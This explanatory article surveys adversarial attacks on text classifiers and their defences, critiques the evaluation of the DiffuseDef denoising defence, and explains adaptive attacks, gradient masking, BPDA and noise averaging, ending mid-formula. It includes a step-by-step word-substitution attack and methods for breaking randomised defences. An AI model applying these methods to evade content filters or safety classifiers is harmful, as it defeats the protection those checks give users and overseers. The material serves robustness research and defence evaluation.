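# Adaptive attacks on published defences, and the risk of publishing a defence

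## How text classifiers are attacked and defended

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for a comment. Most classifiers are now neural networks, and one that labels ordinary text almost perfectly can still go wrong when someone changes two or three words. An adversarial attack is a deliberate search for such changes. A defence is a change to the model, its training or its inputs that is meant to keep the labels correct under attack. Researchers have published many attacks and defences. Anyone who reads a published defence learns how it works and can use that knowledge to build an adaptive attack, which is designed to beat that particular defence, whereas a static attack takes no account of the defence. Some researchers have asked whether publishing their own defences invites adaptive attacks.

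### Adversarial examples in text

A classifier is a function f that maps a text x to a label. Suppose it correctly gives x the label y. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, count a changed text x′ as a valid adversarial example when f(x′) ≠ y and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε, where Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1 and ε is a minimum that the experimenter picks. The score stands in for a person's judgement that the text still reads the same way. It usually comes from a separate neural network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns each text into a vector. The score is higher when the two vectors point in more similar directions.

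An attacker can alter every pixel of a photograph by too little for anyone to see, but any change to a sentence is visible to a reader who compares the two versions. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore lists four constraints an attacker may have to respect: the new text should keep the meaning, add no grammatical errors, stay close to the original letter by letter, and look as if nobody had tampered with it. Which of these matter depends on the case. Someone trying to slip a plagiarised paper past a checker needs good grammar, while people who share a pirated PDF know that somebody altered it and do not care as long as the meaning survives.

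### The two-stage word attack

An imaginary classifier scores the invented review "A slow start, but a moving and clever film" as 0.92 positive and 0.08 negative. The attacker cannot see inside the classifier, but can submit texts and read the scores. In the first stage, the attacker deletes each word in turn and notes how far the positive score moves.

| Word removed | Positive score | Drop from 0.92 |
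|---|---|---|
| clever | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| moving | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| film | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| start | 0.93 | −0.01 |
| slow | 0.97 | −0.05 |

The attacker skips "a", "but" and "and", since changing such words tends to break the grammar, and starts the second stage at the top of the list. For "clever", the candidates are "smart" (0.86), "ingenious" (0.81) and "cunning" (0.64). None takes the score below one half, so the attacker keeps "cunning", which lowers it most, and then tries to replace "moving". The candidates are now "touching" (0.58), "affecting" (0.52) and "stirring" (0.45), and "stirring" flips the label. The review now reads "A slow start, but a stirring and cunning film", which most people would still take as praise. The attack took 16 queries, with one for the original, nine for the deletions and six for the substitutes.

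In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) published this procedure as TextFooler. For each word, it draws up to 50 candidates from a set of word vectors that places synonyms close together. It discards candidates with a different part of speech, then any that push the similarity of the whole text below the floor. If several candidates flip the label, it keeps the one that leaves the text closest to the original. The team tested TextFooler on BERT, a widely used language model, which they had trained to classify IMDB film reviews. The attack cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing about 6% of the words.

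Most of TextFooler's effect comes from how it ranks words to choose which ones to change. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on a set of short film reviews, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. A defence that only scrambles the ranking could therefore look strong against TextFooler even though an attacker could still find the damaging substitutions another way.

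BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) is one of two other attacks of the same design that appear in nearly every evaluation. It ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them, and takes its substitutes from BERT. Because BERT was trained to predict hidden words, its substitutes fit the surrounding sentence. The attack leaves the target word visible when generating substitutes, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well produce "dog". For sentiment tasks it also needs a dictionary to remove antonyms, since BERT can produce "bad" as a substitute for "good". On IMDB reviews, it reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4% with an average of 454 queries per text, while TextFooler needed 1,134.

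*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) lets the attacker misspell words as well as replace them, by inserting a space, dropping a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, or writing a zero for an "o". A misspelt word is often missing from the classifier's vocabulary, so the classifier treats it as unknown and loses the information it carried. The team tested the attack on commercial services and reported a 100% success rate on IMDB reviews against Amazon's and Microsoft's. They also told the companies what they had found, and the companies said they would fix the faults in the next version.

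All three date from 2020 or earlier but remain the usual test, partly because they are easy to run. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) put 16 published attacks into one software package, and running one against a new defence takes a few lines of code. *destroR* (2025), a study of Bangla classifiers, still lists TextFooler among the standard baselines, and *RTD-Guard* (2026), which proposes a detector for altered text, also relies on it. *RTD-Guard* prefers word substitutions, arguing that spell-checkers catch most misspellings and that attacks that rewrite whole sentences succeed less often and drift from the original meaning. The same kinds of edit also work on models that give a text a score instead of a label. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers search systems and reward models, the models that grade a language model's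 answers during training.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they may use. The attacker in the film-review example had black-box access, so they could submit texts and see only the labels and scores. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute anything the owner can, so a white-box test is meant to find the worst case. In the TextBugger paper, Li and colleagues justify such tests, which may seem unrealistically generous to the attacker, by appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

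An attacker with no access to the target can also build the examples on another model. On IMDB reviews, Jin and colleagues found that other models still correctly classified 75% to 90% of the texts that fooled one model, so few of the texts worked on them. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 49% to 68%.

White-box access matters because of gradients. During training, a number called the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list with one entry for each input value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. A single computation thus shows the attacker which way to push everything at once. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack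 on image classifiers, repeats one step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, L the loss, θ the model's parameters, y the correct label and ∇ₓL the gradient. The attacker moves every pixel by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then returns the result to the set of permitted changes, for example those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around single images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better.

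Gradient steps are harder to apply to text than to images. A pixel changed from 0.50 to 0.51 is still a valid pixel, but a word enters the network as a vector, and a vector slightly away from the one for "clever" doesn't correspond to any word. Rounding to the nearest real word may simply give back "clever". *HotFlip* (2017) instead uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible swap of one character or word for another would raise the loss, then makes the most promising swap. *TextGrad* (2022) assigns continuous weights to the possible substitutes, runs PGD on those weights, and then samples words according to them.

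Text is made of discrete tokens, which makes gradient attacks harder to carry out but doesn't make classifiers safe from them. *WADBERT* (2026) presents a model that detects malicious web requests. The model's accuracy after attack ranged from 63% to 84%. The paper describes it as reasonably robust to four black-box attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, but less robust to a white-box attack that follows gradients. These measurements are incomplete because nobody had established that the altered requests were still valid or still malicious.

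### How robustness is measured

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, giving it a clean accuracy of 90%. An attacker targets those 900 reviews and makes the classifier mislabel 720 of them, using 270,000 queries in total. The attack success rate is 720 out of 900, or 80%, and the average query count is 300 per attacked review. The classifier is still right on 180 of the 1,000 reviews, so its accuracy under attack is 18%. A good defence raises accuracy under attack and the query count, lowers the attack success rate, and leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

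These numbers mean little unless the reader knows the attacker's limits. Li and colleagues set common rules for their 2021 benchmark of defences after finding that earlier papers had each used their own. Attackers could consider at most 50 substitutes for a word, had to keep the similarity score at 0.84 or above, and could change no more than 10% of the words in an IMDB review or 30% in one of the much shorter news items in AG News. The rules also capped the number of queries at 50 times the length of the text. Under these rules, TextFooler reduced an undefended BERT's accuracy on AG News from 94.5% to 19.1%. Later work on defences, including the 2024 paper on DiffuseDef, adopted the same limits.

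Many of the reported successes may not be adversarial examples, because the attack changed the text's meaning. Morris and colleagues showed people pairs of texts from before and after TextFooler had changed them, and asked whether the meaning had survived. The average answer was 3.28 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree". One review had praised "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", which the attack changed to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A classifier could reasonably label the second version negative. When the team tightened the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar check, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

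The paper that introduced the attack had reported a better result, with human readers giving the altered film reviews the same label as the originals 92% of the time. The two results are partly compatible, since a sentence can lose some of its meaning and still be recognisably a positive or negative review. But other studies raise similar doubts about other attacks. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four common ways of choosing substitutes produce a large fraction of invalid ones. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran 14 attack methods and had people check the output. They found that around 90% of the examples changed the meaning or misled the human readers too. Low accuracy under attack can therefore overstate how fragile a model is, but the measure is still useful for comparing two defences under identical rules,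 which is how most papers use it.

### Three families of defence

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, sort existing defences into adversarial training, ensembles and denoisers, and combine all three in their own method.

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between two optimisers:

min over θ of the average of ( max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

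The inner part searches for the permitted change δ that does the most harm, and the outer part adjusts the parameters θ to reduce that harm. With text, a defender can run an attack such as TextFooler on the training set and add the results with their correct labels, or run PGD directly on the word vectors. With PGD, it doesn't matter if the altered vectors fall between words, because the defender only needs a hard training case, not a written sentence. FreeLB++, which works on word vectors, did best against TextFooler in the 2021 benchmark, raising BERT's accuracy on AG News from 19.1% to 51.5% without reducing clean accuracy. The usual weakness is overfitting to the attack used in training, so the model may do poorly against another.

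An ensemble defence typically makes random variants of the incoming text by masking some words or replacing them with synonyms, classifies each variant and merges the results. The defender hopes that a substitution that changes the result for one variant will not change it for most of them. This takes a lot of compute; for AG News, the benchmark used 100 variants of every text. The way the defender merges the results also matters a great deal. With SAFER, an ensemble that swaps in synonyms, BERT kept 31.8% accuracy under TextFooler when the defender averaged the scores and 78.6% when the defender used voting. Li and colleagues were cautious about the second figure because voting pushes the reported scores close to 0 or 1, which leaves little information for an attacker who ranks words by small changes in the score. They warned that the field lacked good attacks on voting ensembles.

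Denoisers try to undo the attacker's changes before the classifier gives its answer. Some rewrite the text, while others adjust the vectors the model computes from it, moving them back towards those an unaltered text would have produced. Because there is no way to know in advance which inputs have been altered, clean texts go through the denoiser too, and their meaning may change. Results can also vary widely between kinds of text. In tests by Li and colleagues of ATINTER, a language model that rewrites each input before classification, accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 68% on short news items and 25% on the much longer IMDB reviews, although accuracy on clean text was about 94% for both.

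## DiffuseDef and the warning in its ethics statement

DiffuseDef is a defence for text classifiers based on language models such as BERT. Li and colleagues at Imperial College London posted it in 2024 and published it in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They reported higher accuracy under attack than with any earlier defence they compared, and ended the paper by warning that someone might design an attack specifically for DiffuseDef. How well such an attack would work depends on where the reported robustness comes from. The formulas and the team's experiments give a partial answer.

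### The method step by step

A BERT classifier has an encoder, which turns a text into a hidden state h, and a classifier layer, which predicts a label from h. The hidden state is a table of numbers with one row for each token (a word or a piece of a word). DiffuseDef puts a denoiser, which the team calls the diffusion layer, between the encoder and the classifier layer.

Training begins with the encoder and the classifier layer. Li and colleagues train these with an existing method, either FreeLB++ or RSMI, a 2023 defence that combines random noise with the masking of words. They then freeze both parts and train only the diffusion layer, using the same idea as the diffusion models that generate images. They take the hidden state of an unaltered text, pick a step number t at random (between 1 and 30 for AG News) and add noise:

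hₜ = √ᾱₜ · h + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n

Here n is a table of the same shape as h, filled with independent random draws that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A fixed schedule gives each step a small variance βₜ. The symbol αₜ stands for 1 − βₜ, and ᾱₜ is the product of all the α values up to step t. At higher steps ᾱₜ is smaller, so less of h remains and there is more noise. The diffusion layer receives hₜ and t and outputs an estimate of the noise, n̂(hₜ, t). Training adjusts the layer to minimise its squared error:

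average of ‖ n − n̂(hₜ, t) ‖²

At this stage the layer is trained only on random noise, not on adversarial examples. The team assumes that a layer that can remove random noise will also remove much of the effect of an attacker's substitutions on the hidden state. If so, the defence should not overfit to one attack as adversarial training can.

When a text arrives for classification, DiffuseDef does the following:

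1. The encoder computes h.
2. The defence makes ten copies of h and adds a small amount of noise to each, using the formula above with t = 1.
3. Each copy goes through five denoising steps, counting down from t = 5 to t = 1:

   hₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · ( hₜ − (βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ)) · n̂(hₜ, t) ) + √βₜ · z

   where z is a fresh draw of noise.
4. The defence averages the ten results, and the classifier layer labels the average.

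DiffuseDef runs the encoder once and repeats only the diffusion layer, a single transformer layer, whereas most ensembles run the whole model once for every copy. For a text of 256 tokens, Li and colleagues report 267 billion operations for DiffuseDef, compared with 46 billion for plain BERT and 459 billion each for two older ensembles, SAFER and RanMask, using ten copies.

One of the team's examples is a news item about Manchester United apologising to Liverpool for an attack on the club's website. An attacker changes "Manchester United" to "Manchester Nations", and the classifier's label changes from Sports to World. Li and colleagues used BERT's own word predictor to convert the hidden states back into words after different numbers of denoising steps. After one or two steps, "nations" was still there and the label was still wrong. After three, "nations" had become "s" and the label was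 Sports again. After five, "united" had returned. Denoising also replaced several unaltered words with "the", but it kept the names of the clubs, which are enough to identify the topic.

### How much noise the defence adds

Li and colleagues do not report how much randomness ends up in the hidden state, but a reader can calculate it from their settings. The first variance, β₁, is 0.0001, so ᾱ₁ is 0.9999 and the noise in the second step of the list has a standard deviation of √0.0001 = 0.01 for each number in the hidden state. Averaging ten independent draws divides this by √10, giving about 0.003.

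That calculation covers only the initial noise. In the published algorithm each denoising step also adds noise, through the term √βₜ · z, and these later draws are larger. The schedule rises in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02. If it reaches 0.02 at step 30, the last training step for AG News, the denoising steps add the following amounts:

| Denoising step | Variance βₜ | Standard deviation of the added noise |
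|---|---|---|
| t = 5 | 0.0028 | 0.053 |
| t = 4 | 0.0022 | 0.046 |
| t = 3 | 0.0015 | 0.038 |
| t = 2 | 0.0008 | 0.028 |
| t = 1 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |

The variances of independent draws add, so if the diffusion layer removed none of this noise, each copy would end with a standard deviation of about 0.086, and the average of ten copies would have one of about 0.027. DiffuseDef is thus roughly nine times as noisy as the initial draw alone would suggest. Its answer to the same text can vary slightly between queries, so an attacker who compares scores before and after deleting a word measures some of that variation along with the effect of the deletion.

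The amount of noise also differs between training and inference. During training, a hidden state at step 5 carried noise with a standard deviation of about 0.086. At inference, the diffusion layer receives a hidden state with noise of only 0.01 but treats it as if it were from step 5. Li and colleagues do this on purpose. They assume the input is already partway through the denoising process, and they keep the number of steps small so that the result does not drift far from h. Presumably the attacker's changes take the place of the missing noise, although those changes come from chosen words and need not resemble random draws.

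### Results against standard attacks

The team attacked 1,000 texts from each test set with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, and averaged the results over five runs. These are the AG News figures for BERT-based models. The first four columns are percentages, and the last is the average number of queries TextFooler needed for a successful attack.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Under BERT-Attack | Queries (TextFooler) |
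|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 10.2 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 348 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.0 | 54.7 | 56.5 | 44.6 | 426 |
| RSMI | 94.3 | 52.6 | 56.7 | 55.4 | 680 |
| ATINTER | 94.2 | 68.0 | 59.0 | 81.0 | 527 |
| DiffuseDef on FreeLB++ | 94.8 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 84.6 | 877 |
| DiffuseDef on RSMI | 93.8 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 84.4 | 894 |

The figures for plain BERT and FreeLB++ differ a little from those in the 2021 benchmark because Li and colleagues trained their own versions. DiffuseDef raises accuracy under TextFooler by about 30 points over FreeLB++ alone and lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 points. The gain was larger on the longer IMDB reviews, where accuracy under TextFooler rose from 44.2% to 82.1%. It was smaller on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Accuracy there rose from 45.6% to 66.7%, still well below the clean accuracy of 90.3%. Replacing BERT with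 RoBERTa, a related language model, gave similar results.

Li and colleagues also report that attacks on DiffuseDef need more than twice as many queries as attacks on the other methods. Their figures support this for FreeLB++ on AG News and IMDB, but not for RSMI. On AG News, TextFooler needed 877 queries against DiffuseDef and 680 against RSMI, and on IMDB it needed 3,174 and 2,840. Like DiffuseDef, RSMI is randomised, and they attribute the high query counts of such defences to the noise, which makes the scores uncertain and the vulnerable words harder to find.

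The attackers also had more queries available than they typically used. The benchmark's cap of 50 queries per token allows about 2,565 for an average AG News text, nearly three times as many as TextFooler used in an average successful attack. TextFooler goes through its list of words once and then stops. Sending the same text again would gain nothing against an ordinary classifier, which would return the same scores.

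### Where the robustness comes from

A randomised defence can score well against TextFooler in two ways. It can make the classifier less sensitive to substitutions, so that fewer adversarial examples exist, or its noise can stop TextFooler from finding the ones that still exist. Accuracy under attack does not distinguish between these, but only the first would give much protection against an attacker who knows about the noise.

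Li and colleagues removed one component at a time and attacked the model again on AG News:

| Version | Under TextFooler (%) | Under BERT-Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DiffuseDef | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| Without adversarial training | 80.3 | 80.5 |
| One copy instead of ten | 64.2 | 54.9 |
| Ten noised copies, no denoising | 57.1 | 47.7 |

Adversarial training contributes least to the protection. Without it, the model still keeps 80.3% accuracy, compared with 10.2% for undefended BERT. Nearly all the protection therefore comes from the inference steps, which TextFooler was not designed to deal with.

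The version without denoising does little better than FreeLB++ alone, which scored 54.7%, because only the initial noise remains, and the noise calculation shows that it averages out to about 0.003. But this experiment does not isolate the effect of the denoiser. Each denoising step in the published algorithm removes estimated noise and adds fresh noise, so leaving out the steps eliminates both operations. A version that denoised without adding noise would have separated the two effects, but the team does not report one.

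The result for a single copy is some evidence that the noise does not account for all of the defence's robustness, since averaging ten copies makes the model less random yet raises accuracy by 20 points. Chance errors may explain part of this gain. An attack succeeds as soon as one query returns the wrong label, and every query to a randomised model gets a new draw of noise. If a borderline text had a 1% chance of being misclassified on each query, an attacker who made 400 queries would have a 98% chance of at least one success. Averaging removes many of these errors. The 64.2% for a single copy may therefore understate its robustness, because some of the texts that beat it would get the right label on a second try.

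The team also measured how much the classifier's score falls when an attacker deletes the most important word in each text. Large falls were notably rarer with DiffuseDef than with FreeLB++. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that vulnerable words are harder to find, but it could equally mean that the model relies less on any one word, which would be a real improvement. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the result, because it would tend to increase the largest fall in a list of measurements. A model whose scores are very close to 0 or 1, like the voting ensembles in the 2021 benchmark, would produce the same pattern, but the team does not report how confident DiffuseDef is.

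The denoiser seems to remove only a modest part of the change that an attack makes to the hidden states. With FreeLB++, DiffuseDef reduced the average distance between the hidden states of a clean text and its adversarial version from 12.53 to 10.66, or by about 15%. With RSMI, the distance fell from 9.72 to 8.61. A small shift can be enough to restore the correct label if most adversarial examples only just cross the boundary between two labels, which is likely because the attacks stop at the first success.

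One result is hard to reconcile with the published formulas. Li and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps from 1 to 30. With a single copy, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 58% to 65%. With ten copies, it was high from the start and barely changed. Yet with one step the algorithm reduces, almost exactly, to

h + 0.01 · n − 0.01 · n̂(h₁, 1) + 0.01 · z

so it shifts each number by only around 0.01, unless the estimated noise is much larger than anything the layer met in training. The attacker's changes are bigger than that. Even if the distance of 12.53 were spread over all 768 numbers for each of 256 tokens, it would come to nearly 0.03 per number. The paper offers no explanation of how such a small adjustment could lift accuracy from the 57.1% of the version without denoising to somewhere near 84%. The diffusion layer may respond unusually strongly to attacked texts, or the code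 may use a different noise schedule from the one in the paper. Until someone finds out which it is, nobody can say with much confidence what an attacker would have to overcome.

### Attacks with access to the model

Li and colleagues also ran two white-box attacks. T-PGD adapts projected gradient descent to text, and SemAttack applies an optimisation method from image attacks to the vectors that represent words. The table gives the percentage accuracy under each attack.

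| Defence | T-PGD, AG News | T-PGD, IMDB | SemAttack, AG News | SemAttack, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 3.0 | 41.5 | 1.3 |
| FreeLB++ | 19.6 | 15.5 | 58.2 | 3.4 |
| DiffuseDef on FreeLB++ | 59.4 | 50.3 | 68.1 | 28.2 |
| RSMI | 79.6 | 43.3 | n/a | n/a |
| DiffuseDef on RSMI | 81.7 | 48.4 | n/a | n/a |

Against T-PGD and SemAttack, DiffuseDef improves on its base model in every case where the team could run the attack, but it does much worse than against TextFooler. The FreeLB++ version's accuracy falls from 84.5% under TextFooler to 59.4% under T-PGD on AG News, and from 82.1% to 28.2% under SemAttack on IMDB. Other researchers designed these attacks before DiffuseDef existed, so 28.2% is at best an upper limit on the accuracy it would keep against someone who set out to break it.

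The RSMI results show that gradient access does not guarantee a strong attack. On AG News, RSMI kept 52.6% accuracy under TextFooler, which uses only the model's output scores, and 79.6% under T-PGD, which has full access to the model. An attacker with full access could also run TextFooler, so 79.6% cannot be RSMI's worst-case accuracy. RSMI's randomness may be making the gradients unreliable. DiffuseDef is random too, so the same problem could have inflated its accuracy under T-PGD.

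White-box access does not make an attack adaptive, because an attacker can have all of a model's parameters and still run a standard procedure that ignores its noise. Li and colleagues describe no attack adapted to the denoiser or the ensemble, and none that averages scores or gradients over repeated draws of the noise, which is the usual first step against a randomised defence. Their appendix gives the standard benchmark limits on similarity, substitutes and changed words, but no settings for handling randomness. The instructions published with their code run the attacks through the TextAttack package, with options for the attack's name, the share of words it may change and the number of denoising steps.

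The team tested DiffuseDef against five attacks, on three datasets and two base models, and ran an ablation. This evaluation is more thorough than those in many papers on text defences. It followed the rules of the 2021 benchmark, which do not require authors to try to break their own method.

### The warning

In their one-paragraph ethics statement, Li and colleagues describe DiffuseDef and its benefits. They then acknowledge that it cannot stop every attack if there are no limits on the attacker, such as how many words may change or how similar the new text must be to the original. They end by naming a potential risk, "the creation of new adversarial attacks devised specifically for DiffuseDef".

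The acknowledgement of limits is useful because a spammer trying to get past a filter does not have to follow the benchmark's rules, and the accuracy figures apply only to attackers who follow them.

The sentence about new attacks is much less informative. Li and colleagues do not say whether they tried to build such an attack, or how much of the 84.5% they would expect to remain under one. They also leave out who might want to attack DiffuseDef, what access that person would need and who would be harmed. They do not discuss their release of the code, which lets anyone train a copy and practise attacks on it. The separate limitations section covers only the extra parameters and computing time, so readers learn there that DiffuseDef is slower than plain BERT. A fuller ethics statement could have added in one sentence that nobody had tested the defence against an attacker who knew how it worked,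 which readers now have to work out from the experiments.

The ethics statement also describes an attack designed for DiffuseDef only as something others might do in future. The team was in the best position to carry out such an attack, and users would have learned from the result how much protection they were getting. Somebody else could still have built a better attack later.

### The search for an adaptive attack

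Two years after the paper first appeared, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) looked for such attacks in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey of research that uses diffusion models to attack or defend other models. They found no published adaptive attack that had broken DiffuseDef. They also found none that had broken MaskPure, which repeatedly masks random words and fills them in again with a language model, or an earlier mask-and-fill defence that inspired both lines of work.

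For images, by contrast, researchers have broken DiffPure, a well-known denoiser, by following gradients back through its whole chain of denoising steps. In their survey, Alotaibi and Ahmed regard the lack of a similar test for text as the most direct gap in the literature and one of the easiest to fill, since the defences are public and the method is known. They are recommending as research what Li and colleagues listed as a risk.

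The absence of a published attack is weak evidence that DiffuseDef is robust, because there is no sign that anyone has tried and failed. The survey, whose search ended in May 2026, could also have missed an attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe it as a narrative review without a protocol fixed in advance, and they acknowledge that it thinly covers computer security conferences, where some work on breaking defences appears. Their search terms all included "diffusion model" or "score-based", so they could have missed a paper that attacked a dozen text defences, including DiffuseDef, but described them in other words. They had two language models repeat the screening, and both agreed with the inclusion of all 50 papers. But the models worked from the same list of 154 candidates, so they could not have found a paper that the search had missed.

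## What makes an attack adaptive

Li and colleagues ran white-box attacks on DiffuseDef, in which the attacker could see every parameter, but the attacks were not adaptive. The distinction between white-box and adaptive attacks comes from computer security. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) explained it for neural networks.

### Static and adaptive attacks

He et al. describe two attackers. A static adversary is unaware of any defence and uses existing attacks without tailoring them. An adaptive adversary knows which defences protect the model and can adjust the attack to them. Both have white-box access to the classifier, so they differ only in what they know about the defence and how they use that knowledge.

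One defence in the study rounds the brightness of each pixel to a few levels before classification, which wipes out small changes. A static attacker alters an image until the classifier mislabels it, but the rounding may then undo the alteration. He and colleagues checked after every step of their search whether the rounded image was still mislabelled. On images of handwritten digits, with the harshest rounding, they succeeded every time but needed changes nearly three times as large as without the defence.

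In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) added the condition that the attacker builds an adaptive attack after the defender has fully specified the defence. Only the threat model limits what the attacker may do. If the defender then changes the defence, the evaluator has to start again with an attack on the new version.

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack, while He and colleagues define an adaptive attacker. Defining the attack is more useful, because an attacker can know all about a defence without using that knowledge. A simple test is whether the attacker would have done anything differently against a different defence. If not, the attack is static.

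An adaptive attack is not necessarily a strong one. ME-Net is an image defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs them. Its original evaluation used two attacks designed specifically for it and an existing method. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that both of the specially designed attacks did much worse than the existing method.

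A larger query budget also does not make an attack adaptive, since a static attack such as TextFooler would leave most of it unused. An attacker who knows that a defence is random can use the extra queries. Tramèr and colleagues found that one randomised image classifier mislabelled even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image until the classifier mislabelled it.

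### Three hard cases

Suppose an attacker has all of DiffuseDef's parameters but computes gradients only through the encoder and the classifier layer, leaving out the denoiser. This attack is white-box but static. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a widely used guide to testing defences, tells evaluators to attack the full defence from end to end. An attacker who includes the denoiser but treats one draw of its noise as fixed has adapted to only part of the defence.

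An attacker with only black-box access who has read the DiffuseDef paper knows that the defence draws new noise for every query, so they can send each text many times and average the scores. This attack is adaptive even though the attacker never sees the model's parameters. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to black-box threat models too, but they allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh noise for each input qualifies, but a single random vector that the defender always adds to the model's output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

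An old attack with new settings is harder to classify. Tramèr and colleagues reran PGD, which the original evaluation had already used, on one image ensemble. By tripling the step size and running 250 steps instead of 10, they cut the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 10%. They chose these settings by watching how the attack behaved on this defence, without needing to know how the defence worked. This is probably best called a static attack run properly, since default settings come from tests on older models and may be wrong for a new defence. Either way, the original evaluation was too weak even as a static test.

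### Obfuscated gradients

Many defences look strong because they prevent an attacker from computing a useful gradient. The model still makes the same errors on nearby inputs, but an attacker who follows the gradient doesn't find them. Researchers call this gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues call it "obfuscated gradients" when the defence's design makes it inevitable.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" identifies three reasons a defence's gradients may be useless to an attacker. The defence may include a step, such as rounding, that has no useful derivative. It may be random, so that a gradient computed from one draw of the noise points the wrong way for the next. Or it may pass the input through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows too large to use.

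"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks could not reduce their accuracy below the claimed level.

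An evaluator can often spot the problem without knowing the cause. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- An attack that takes one gradient step does better than one that takes many.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attacker who may change the input without limit still fails on some inputs.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradients do not.
- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack more successful.

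RSMI, one of DiffuseDef's base models, shows the second sign, since its accuracy on AG News was higher under the white-box T-PGD attack than under TextFooler. The comparison isn't perfect because the two attacks search different sets of changes.

### Replacing a step that has no gradient

A network computes its output in a forward pass, from the input through each layer in turn. It computes gradients in a backward pass, from the output back to the input. A rounding step blocks the backward pass because its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

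Write the defended model as f(g(x)), where g is the defence's preprocessing and f is the classifier. Many such defences clean up the input while changing it as little as possible, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can then treat the derivative of g as 1, which gives, at a particular input x̂,

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂  ≈  ∇ᵤ f(u) at u = g(x̂)

In other words, the attacker runs the real preprocessing, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the original input.

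If a defence rounds brightness to the nearest tenth, a pixel at 0.52 reaches the classifier as 0.5. Moving the pixel to 0.521 doesn't change that, so the gradient through the whole defence is zero. But the classifier's own gradient at 0.5 might show that the score for the correct label rises by 3 for each unit of brightness. The attacker therefore lowers the pixel in steps of 0.02. The rounded value stays at 0.5 when the pixel is at 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46. At 0.44 it drops to 0.4, and the score falls by about 0.3.

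The general version works for any layer. The attacker finds a smooth function that behaves roughly like the layer, then uses the real layer in the forward pass and the smooth function in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues named this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). When they used the smooth function in both passes, the attack became far weaker or failed, presumably because they were attacking a different model.

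Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against thermometer encoding, a defence that turns the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 80% under a white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples copied from another model, which is again the second warning sign. The BPDA attack replaced each jump from zero to one with a gradual ramp in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust.

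BPDA needs an approximation that is close enough to the real step, and Tramèr and colleagues warn against using it on a function just because the function lacks a gradient.

### Averaging over randomness

For a random defence, the attacker wants the gradient of its average output. Write fᵣ(x) for the output when the defence's random draw is r. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from n separate draws:

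∇ₓ E[ fᵣ(x) ]  =  E[ ∇ₓ fᵣ(x) ]  ≈  (1/n) · ( ∇ₓ fᵣ₁(x) + … + ∇ₓ fᵣₙ(x) )

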